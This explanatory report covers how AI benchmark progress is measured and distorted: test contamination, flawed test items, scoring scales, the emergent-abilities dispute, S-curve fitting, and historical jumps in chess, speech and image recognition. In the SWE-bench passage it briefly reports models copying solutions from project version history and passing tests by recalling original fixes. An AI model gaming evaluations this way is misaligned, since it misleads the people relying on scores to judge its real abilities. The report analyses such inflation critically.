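| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

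The scores of the frontier models of the time barely dropped, and the biggest drops were mostly among small models. Even these models solved most of the new problems they were expected to solve. Small gaps mean little on tests of this size. For example, one Mistral model's 3-point drop was only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

Some of the gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 6.2 points lower on GSM1k with the standard prompt but 2.3 points lower with an alternative one. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but it handled that prompt badly and solved only about a fifth of the problems. With the alternative prompt, it solved about three quarters of GSM8K and scored 6.4 points lower on GSM1k.

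The split from the worked example also applies to two generations of Meta's models. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B (the versions without chat training), scores rose by 26.5 points on GSM8K and 26.2 on GSM1k, so nearly all of the gain was genuine. For the smallest models of the same generations, scores rose by 36.1 points on GSM8K and 33.2 on GSM1k, so about 3 points of the gain were specific to GSM8K.

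To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen in training. For a text of c characters made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

so that a higher value suggests greater familiarity. The rank correlation between familiarity and the size of the drop was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the drop, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and only moderate familiarity, perhaps because its training included step-by-step feedback that leaked the reasoning behind GSM8K answers. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and hardly dropped at all. Finding test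 questions in a model's training data is thus a reason to run this kind of experiment, but it doesn't show that the score is inflated.

### Training for the test task

GSM1k uses the same style of question as GSM8K, so a model that has practised that style will do well on both. A re-created test can't detect this kind of preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) instead gave all models the same practice before comparing them.

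They took 56 models, none of them with chat training, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is the score, C is the training compute, cₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance score r, and ε is random error. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

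Next, the researchers trained every model further on the same material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also gave the extra training only to some of the older models, which produced an advantage slightly larger than that of the newer models. Training both groups further removed this advantage.

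Another result makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer text a model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no apparent advantage under this method. An advantage appeared when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options. Since the questions hadn't changed, the advantage probably came from skill with the format.

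Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training for the task as cheating, and a model that has practised word problems is better at new ones. But older models could gain the same 7 and 19 points from a small amount of extra training, so those gains are poor evidence that developers have become better at turning compute into ability more broadly. Improvements from using more compute remain, because the equation accounts for them separately. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

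### Questions newer than the model

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. For current models, re-creating a test once isn't enough, because the new version can leak too. Scale AI kept GSM1k private for this reason, and promised to release it by the end of 2025 at the latest. (Privacy may not make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it does, though only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private.)

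Other benchmarks keep adding questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems along with their publication dates, MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and SWE-rebench gathers new software repair tasks. A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training ended, although it may have been trained on many similar ones.

Such designs make it easier to compare models at one moment than to measure progress over time, because each batch of questions may be harder or easier than the last. If one year's best model scores 70% on that year's competition and the next year's best scores 75% on a new one, the 5-point rise could come entirely from easier problems. Running the older model on the newer competition solves this, as long as the developer still offers that model. To check for contamination, an analyst can also look for a sudden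 fall in one model's scores on problems published after its training ended. If the scores of models whose training ended later don't fall at the same point, the problems probably didn't get harder, and contamination is the better explanation.

### Faulty questions in coding and mathematics tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair problems, provides evidence that contamination affects current frontier models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, which it had published in August 2024. The problems come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce at least some of the original human-written fixes.

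OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI audited only problems that models struggled with, but the 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems.

The two defects can combine. Suppose a test looks for a function name that appears in the original fix but not in the problem description. A model that writes a correct fix from scratch will fail, but one that remembers the original will pass. As models solve more of the sound problems, the remaining differences in their scores may increasingly depend on whether they remember the original fixes.

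OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and the frontier score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, found that about 30% of the tasks were flawed, and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project's version history.

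If 30% of the 731 public tasks are flawed, about 512 are sound. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 flawed ones, roughly a third of all the flawed tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a flawed test can still accept some correct solutions. But the high score alone doesn't show that the model solved the tasks as intended.

Mathematics tests also contain errors. Epoch AI's 2026 revision of FrontierMath, its set of extremely difficult problems, addressed errors in 42% of them. Few people have the expertise to check such problems by hand, so researchers are looking for ways to choose which ones to check first. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by overall performance, asked each one every question 20 times, and flagged questions on which weaker models did suspiciously better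 than stronger ones. Depending on which six models they used, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA questions and 4% to 28% of GSM8K questions. Because the flagged share varies this much with the choice of models, it is not an estimate of the error rate, and a flag is only a reason for a person to check the question.

Faulty questions hold scores down and contamination pushes them up, so the two can hide each other. Suppose that a share e of the questions reject every correct answer, and that a model has memorised the expected answers to a share m, spread evenly over sound and faulty questions. If it would solve a share p of sound questions unaided, its score is

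m + (1 − m)(1 − e)p

If 20% of a test's questions are faulty and neither model has memorised any, a model that can solve 50% scores 40% and one that can solve 80% scores 64%, so the true gain of 30 points is measured as 24. If the second model has memorised one question in six, it scores 70%, and the measured gain equals the true gain of 30 points. Correcting only the faulty questions would then make the estimate worse, because the first score would rise to 50% and the second to about 83%, a gain of 33 points.

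## Choosing a scale and fitting a curve to one benchmark

Even for a clean series of scores, the rate of progress depends on which gains count as equal. In percentage points, the step from 50% to 75% is more than three times as big as the step from 90% to 97.5%. On the other scales in this table, the second step is bigger.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Halvings of the error rate | Log-odds | Elo points |
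|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 0.14 | 2.40 | 417 |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% to 97.5% | 7.5 | 2 | 1.47 | 255 |

### What constant progress means on each scale

Measured in percentage points, constant progress means the best system can do the same number of extra tasks every year. This can't last long, because a score can't pass 100%.

On a logarithmic scale of the error rate, constant progress means cutting errors by the same proportion each year. Progress on a hard test barely shows on this scale. A system whose score rises from 1% to 10% can do ten times as many tasks, but its error rate falls only from 99% to 90%, which on this scale is about a seventh of the distance covered by halving the error rate.

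Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)). Going from 50% to 75% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 3:1, a log-odds gain of ln 3, or 1.10. Going from 90% to 97.5% raises them from 9:1 to 39:1, a gain of ln(39/9), or 1.47. On this scale, constant progress means the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Its weakness is that it magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, going from 196 correct answers to 197 adds about as much log-odds as going from 99 to 132, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

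Elo ratings are log-odds multiplied by about 174. The Elo column in the table treats the benchmark as an opponent that a system beats by answering correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the ratings given to chess puzzles. On Arena the opponents are other models, so constant progress means each year's best model wins the same share of votes against the previous year's best. That can mislead when voters' prompts are easy, because two models that both answer them perfectly will split the votes even if one is far better at hard problems.

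The time horizon uses human task time as its scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Constant progress on this scale means a constant doubling time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. The units are easy to understand, but someone has to time people on every task, and tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for a machine. For example, a computer can add up a thousand numbers almost instantly, though this takes a person a long time.

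Ho and colleagues compared log-odds with the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025. A straight-line fit from a model's log-odds on GPQA Diamond to the logarithm of its time horizon explained 75% of the variation. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models, the median was 62%. Steady gains in log-odds therefore tend to accompany a steady doubling time for the time horizon, but the relationship is loose, so progress that speeds up on one scale may not speed up on the other.

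### Correcting for guessing and faulty questions

All of these scales except Elo and human time start from a percentage, and on many tests that percentage includes lucky guesses and leaves out right answers that the key marks wrong. A simple model separates them. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest. It scores the ceiling rate c on the questions it knows and the floor rate f on the others:

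s = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the corrected score:

p = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On a four-option test with a 95% ceiling, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 21%. Such a system can solve about a fifth of the questions and gets nearly half of its score from guessing.

The correction changes the measured rate of improvement as well as the scores. On the same test, a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 0.81 log-odds before correction. The corrected scores are 21% and 50%, a gain of 1.30 log-odds.

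The corrected score is accurate only if the floor and the ceiling are. A system that can rule out two of the four options guesses correctly 50% of the time, so the formula counts some of its correct guesses as knowledge. Scores near the floor are mostly chance. A score of 27% on GPQA Diamond corresponds to a corrected 3% with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true value could easily be zero.

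Near the top of a benchmark, results depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, a raw score of 93% corrects to 91%, or 2.27 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 95%, it corrects to 97%, or 3.53. That difference is larger than the log-odds gain from 50% to 75%. An analyst without an audit of the benchmark's errors should show the result for several ceilings.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

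Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
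| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the model's mistakes fall from five to two per answer, but its score on whole answers stays low. The score then jumps from 35% to 90% as per-token accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. A small test makes the jump look even more abrupt. With 200 questions, the model in the top row would score exactly zero about four times in five, and readers of the chart would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

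Multiple-choice scoring can also make a smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 48% on every question, and its successor gives it 52%. Each model picks the option it finds more probable, so accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden quantity rises smoothly but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. Real questions differ, so the thresholds are passed at different times and accuracy rises more gradually.

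### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether scoring rules explain most of the sudden gains in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper's charts usually plot scores against training compute rather than time, but developers use more training compute from year to year, so a jump with compute also shows up in a benchmark's history.

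They gathered dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training compute and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA did the same at about 10<sup>23</sup>. On MMLU, three families of models did no better than guessing at around 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but did clearly better at 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

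Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later succeeded without the architectural change they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. They proposed that a model's accuracy on each token rises smoothly with its size, and that strict scoring turns this into a jump, as in the ten-token example. They tested this on two arithmetic tasks with four GPT-3 models. Accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. They also wrote more test questions and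 found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

A steep curve will also look like a jump when the models tested are far apart in size. The two largest here had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap with no model in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those rules, since common rules will account for many of the jumps whatever their cause. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the right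 answer.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warned that exact match could hide gradual gains, and found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks the models' prediction error was already falling while their scores were still near chance. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation. It doesn't predict the model size at which scores will rise sharply, or explain jumps on tasks where the answer is a single choice.

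For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of text. They plotted scores on twelve tests against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb, whatever the model's size. For MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice tests, the researchers also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, a continuous quantity, and found that it began to rise at the same loss.

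The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. A simple calculation supports this. If a model knows nothing and puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others, its average Brier score is 1.02 (lower is better). If it becomes less overconfident and puts 25% on every option, its score falls to 0.75, even though the average probability it gives to the right answer is still 25%. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability was growing all along.

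*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench scores. The statistic divides the total rise in scores by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

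Other replies find jumps in the models themselves. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure, the largest error on any token in the answer. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so the size at which a jump appears may be partly luck.

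*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes. Altering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, could bring out an ability before it would have appeared on its own. The paper cites the hypothesis that models learn a great many small skills, each abruptly but at different times, which would explain why overall trends are smooth.

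*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a scoring rule can create a jump, and scoring seems to have created most of the jump on arithmetic. The later experiments make it hard to believe that scoring explains every case. Someone measuring progress can often find out whether it explains the jump on a particular benchmark by rescoring saved outputs with partial credit. If the jump disappears, the underlying skill was rising gradually, though the jump may still matter in practice because a program with one wrong token may not run at all.

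### Why a single benchmark traces an S-curve

Scores on benchmarks with many tasks usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even with ordinary scoring. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability. Most of the tasks are of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard. If ability rises by one unit a year, the scores at the end of successive years might be 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The yearly gains are 14, 34, 34 and 14 points, even though ability grows at a constant rate. The score rises fastest as ability passes through the range of difficulty that contains the most tasks.

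Ho and colleagues write this as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. When the tasks are all about equally hard, α is large and the curve is steep. They fit this equation to many benchmarks jointly to build a composite index.

For a single benchmark, suppose that ability rises steadily, so that C = C₀ + gt. Substituting this gives the logistic curve

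s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

with k = αg and t₀ = (D − C₀) / g. The midpoint t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%. The steepness k combines the speed of progress, g, with a property of the test, α. A steep curve therefore doesn't show that AI is improving quickly, though it does determine how long the benchmark stays useful.

Taking log-odds of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

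ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)

The best reason to prefer log-odds for a full series is that steady progress through an ordinary spread of tasks looks steady on that scale. The slope of the fitted line, k units a year, also gives the time a benchmark takes to go from 10% to 90%. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197 and those of 90% are +2.197, so the line must climb 4.39 units, which takes 4.39/k years, or 2.2 years when k = 2. At the midpoint, the score rises at a rate of k/4 a year, or 50 percentage points a year when k = 2.

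The exact shape of the curve is chosen for convenience. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in their 1,324 scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two were about equally good at predicting scores left out of the fit.

### Departures from the curve

Scores on some benchmarks stay near zero for longer than a logistic curve predicts. All-or-nothing scoring can cause this, and so can answer formats that older models fail to follow. Including the flat stretch in the fit makes the curve too shallow and its midpoint too late.

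A plateau below 100% usually points to faulty questions. Suppose the true ceiling is 90% and an analyst assumes 100%. While the system goes from solving 90% of the sound questions to solving 99%, the raw score creeps from 81% to 89%. Its true gain is 2.40 log-odds, but the analyst measures 0.65 and may report a slowdown that never happened. Putting the floor and ceiling into the equation fixes this:

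s(t) = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

The 4.39/k rule then gives the time to go from 10% to 90% of the distance between floor and ceiling.

A cluster of very hard tasks can look just like a ceiling. If 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are moderately hard and the other 30 are far harder, the score climbs to about 70%, stalls, and climbs again later. During the stall, an analyst has to inspect the remaining tasks to learn whether they are broken or merely difficult, because the scores look the same either way. If the tasks are sound, it is better to fit a separate curve to each group.

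The S-curve also assumes that ability rises steadily. When a new method makes ability jump, the score jumps too, and a single logistic curve will fit badly both before and after the jump.

### Fitting a real series

OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, published by the olympiad coach Evan Chen. Epoch AI has run many models on it under a consistent set-up, and one of Epoch's tables gives dated scores up to September 2025. The fit uses only the results that set a new record. Answers are whole numbers up to 999, so guessing almost never works and the curve's floor can be 0%. Without an audit of the problems, the ceiling starts at 100%.

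The next step is to convert each score to log-odds, y, and measure time, t, in years since the first score. The best straight line through the points has the slope

k = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are averages. For these eleven records, that is 17.66 / 5.72, or 3.09 per year. The line crosses zero log-odds in early November 2024, which is the midpoint, and the time from 10% to 90% is 4.39 / 3.09, or about 1.4 years.

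| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% | −4.60 | 1% |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 3% | −3.48 | 2% |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 5% | −2.94 | 11% |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 7% | −2.59 | 14% |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | −2.20 | 29% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 47% | −0.12 | 38% |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 73% | 0.99 | 58% |
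| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | 77% | 1.21 | 67% |
| 9 April 2025 | Grok 3 mini | 78% | 1.27 | 78% |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 84% | 1.66 | 79% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 91% | 2.31 | 91% |

The curve is 19 points too high in July 2024 and 15 points too low that December, because the record jumped from 10% to 47% in between. That jump came from o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The smooth curve spreads the jump over a year and a half, so its slope doesn't match the rate of progress either before or after reasoning models arrived.

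The estimate of k also depends on the fitting method. Fitting to log-odds gives great weight to the lowest scores, where rounding matters most. Epoch's table rounds to whole percentages, so a recorded 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of 1.1 log-odds units. Fitting the curve directly to the percentages gives more weight to mid-range scores, which raises k to about 4.3 and cuts the time from 10% to 90% to about a year.

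Fitting the same curve earlier would have given very different results. These are the log-odds fits to the records available at each of four dates.

| Records up to | Highest score | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Estimated midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% | 1.60 | 2.7 | Late November 2025 |
| September 2024 | 47% | 2.27 | 1.9 | Late March 2025 |
| December 2024 | 73% | 2.78 | 1.6 | Mid-December 2024 |
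| August 2025 | 91% | 3.09 | 1.4 | Early November 2024 |

The midpoint estimated in July 2024 was nearly a year too late. Its 95% confidence interval ran from April 2025 to August 2027, but the record passed 50% before April 2025. The interval allows for scatter around a steady trend, but not for a change in the trend.

Ho and colleagues suspect a similar error in their own estimates, which may make the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. Few models have scored well on those benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat lower end of the curve.

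The ceiling is even less certain at that stage. With the five scores up to July 2024, a curve with a 100% ceiling and one with a 50% ceiling agree to within 0.2 points on all five dates. The reason is that at low scores the logistic curve is almost a pure exponential:

s(t) ≈ c × exp(k(t − t₀))

At low scores, halving the ceiling c has nearly the same effect as moving the midpoint t₀ later, so an earlier midpoint makes up for a lower ceiling. In this case, the midpoint moves earlier, from November to May 2025, and is now the date of a 25% score. Scores of 10% or less aren't enough to distinguish the two curves, although one of them implies that half the problems will never be solved.

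Even the full series doesn't determine the ceiling. Fitting a curve to the percentages with the ceiling free to vary gives a best-fit ceiling of about 85%, below the 91% that GPT-5 had already scored. The quick rise in late 2024 requires a steep curve, which can match the slower gains of 2025 only by levelling off early. The low ceiling therefore reflects a change of pace rather than a limit of the test. An analyst can avoid this error by checking the unsolved problems for mistakes and setting the ceiling before fitting the curve.

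## Telling sudden jumps from smooth trends in long records

It is hard to tell a jump from ordinary unevenness with only a year or two of scores, as in the AIME example. The records for chess, speech and image recognition are longer, some by decades, and span several changes of method. They show the pace before an apparent jump and whether faster progress or a stall followed.

### Forty years of chess ratings

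From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against one another and gave them Elo ratings. The leader at the end of 1984 was a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor. By 2020 the leader was Stockfish 12, a free program for ordinary computers, and the top rating had risen by an average of 54 points a year.

| Period | Top rating at start | Top rating at end | Points gained per year |
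|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 1,631 | 2,935 | 57 |
| 2007–2008 | 2,935 | 3,238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3,238 | 3,241 | 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3,241 | 3,573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3,573 | 3,586 | 4 |

The research group AI Impacts looks for sudden advances in the history of technology, as a guide to what AI might do. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the 2008 jump at four years of progress, which is close to what the table shows. The top rating rose 303 points in one year. At the trend rate of 57 points a year, that gain equals 5.3 years of progress, so the rating ended the year 4.3 years ahead of its trend.

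Part of that gain came from faster computers, which the association adopted at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Subtracting those points leaves a gain of 183, which puts the program itself about 2.2 years ahead of the trend. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump when the new Rybka arrived.

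Then the top rating barely moved for five years. By 2013 it was 34 points below the extrapolated 1984–2007 trend, so the jump had brought forward about five years of ordinary progress without changing the long-run pace.

The same list gives a rough idea of how much software improvements contributed in normal times. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs all ran on the same type of computer, and the top rating rose by 38 points a year, two thirds of the usual pace. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, though the evidence is noisy.

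Famous events don't always show up as jumps. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. On the Swedish list, the best machine didn't pass the best human until 2006. Stockfish 12 changed its method by introducing a neural network to judge positions, but the top rating rose 44 points that year, slightly less than usual.

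Elo ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, both for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. Switching from the lower list to the higher one partway through a series would create a false jump of 264 points, or about five years of progress. The engine tester Stefan Pohl Computer Chess calls its unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because ratings among superhuman programs no longer correspond to human ones.

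### Speech recognition and Go

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers score transcripts of it by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives 43% for a strong system in 1995 and 19.3% for Cambridge University's in 2000. Both systems date from the era of statistical models of speech sounds, and the Cambridge team credited "careful engineering". Deep neural networks later cut many laboratories' error rates to 12–14%, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) reports 5.8% for a combination of several kinds of neural network.

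| Period | Word error rate | Errors removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 6% |
| May 2015 – October 2016 | 8.0% to 5.8% | 20% |

Whether deep learning caused a jump here depends on which earlier trend we compare it with. At the 1995–2000 pace, the error rate would have fallen to 1.7% by 2015, so the actual 8.0% looks like a slowdown. But Grace cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who argued in 2012 that error rates on conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%. If progress had stopped, the earlier rate was zero, and any improvement counts as infinitely many years of progress at that rate. The 1995 figure is also a weak starting point because it predates the test set used for the later results, which comes from a 2000 evaluation.

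The claim in Microsoft's title rests on a human error rate of 5.9%, measured with professional transcribers. IBM researchers measured 5.1% in their own experiment, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) called parity on Switchboard attainable "although not achieved yet". An older estimate of human error was about 4%. The date when machines caught up therefore depends on which human error rate is used, and a headline about that date is not evidence of a sudden jump.

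In Go, coarse measurement made progress look jumpier than it was. Players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker side needs at the start, and Grace estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In the Ing Challenge, where programs played strong young humans, the handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but during another stretch it didn't change for three years. The organisers set handicaps in steps of two stones, so smaller gains went unrecorded until they added up. Grace's data end in 2013, three years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, so they can't be used to tell whether AlphaGo was a jump.

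### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts applies the calculation from the chess example to many technologies. The researchers fit a straight line or an exponential curve to everything before the new record, then compute

years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

For an exponential trend, the values are logarithms. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a long gap between releases from counting as a jump by itself.

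AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity if it is ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend, and a large discontinuity if it is over a hundred years ahead. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if it clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of that trend, which is a matter of judgement.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, is the best-known candidate for a sudden jump in AI. With five guesses allowed per picture, the lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. For AlexNet in 2012, one AI Impacts page gives 15.3%, while its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses 16.4%. The lower figure is for a version also trained on images from outside the competition.

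| Scale | Years of earlier progress in AlexNet's gain (15.3%) | Years ahead of trend (15.3%) | Years ahead of trend (16.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Log-odds | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error rate | 8.1 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

In points, the earlier rate was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 a year, and AlexNet's gain was 25.8 − 15.3 = 10.5, or 4.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. In logarithms, the earlier rate was ln(28.2/25.8) = 0.089 a year, and the gain was ln(25.8/15.3) = 0.52, or 5.9 years. Rounded, the last column matches the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports for the three scales it used.

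A trend based on two competitions is very weak evidence. Measured in percentage points, AlexNet's 15.3% error rate would have been only 1.8 years ahead of the trend if the best 2011 rate had been one point lower, and 7.2 years ahead if it had been one point higher. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

A threshold in years is hard to reach when earlier progress was fast, so the finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity is also less informative than it sounds. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, even a perfect score in 2012 would have been only 9.8 years ahead of the trend, so no system could have qualified on the points scale. On the logarithmic scale, a system would have needed an error rate below about 9.7%.

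The results after AlexNet are better evidence that something had changed. After AlexNet, errors shrank by 38% a year, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011, and the winning error rate fell to about 3.6% by 2015. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. The jump in image recognition began a faster trend, unlike the jump in chess, which was followed by a stall.

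AlexNet's jump, however, came from an old method that finally had enough computing and data. Grace quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, who credited its success to very efficient use of graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks and settings. The network took about a week to train on one machine.

### How common jumps are in other technologies

AI Impacts (2015) covers 38 measures of technological progress, from ship size to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, each putting at least one measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. Because some events affected several measures, there were 88 discontinuities in total, 14 of them large and robust. Neither of the two AI measures, chess ratings and ImageNet error, jumped ahead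 of its trend by ten years or more.

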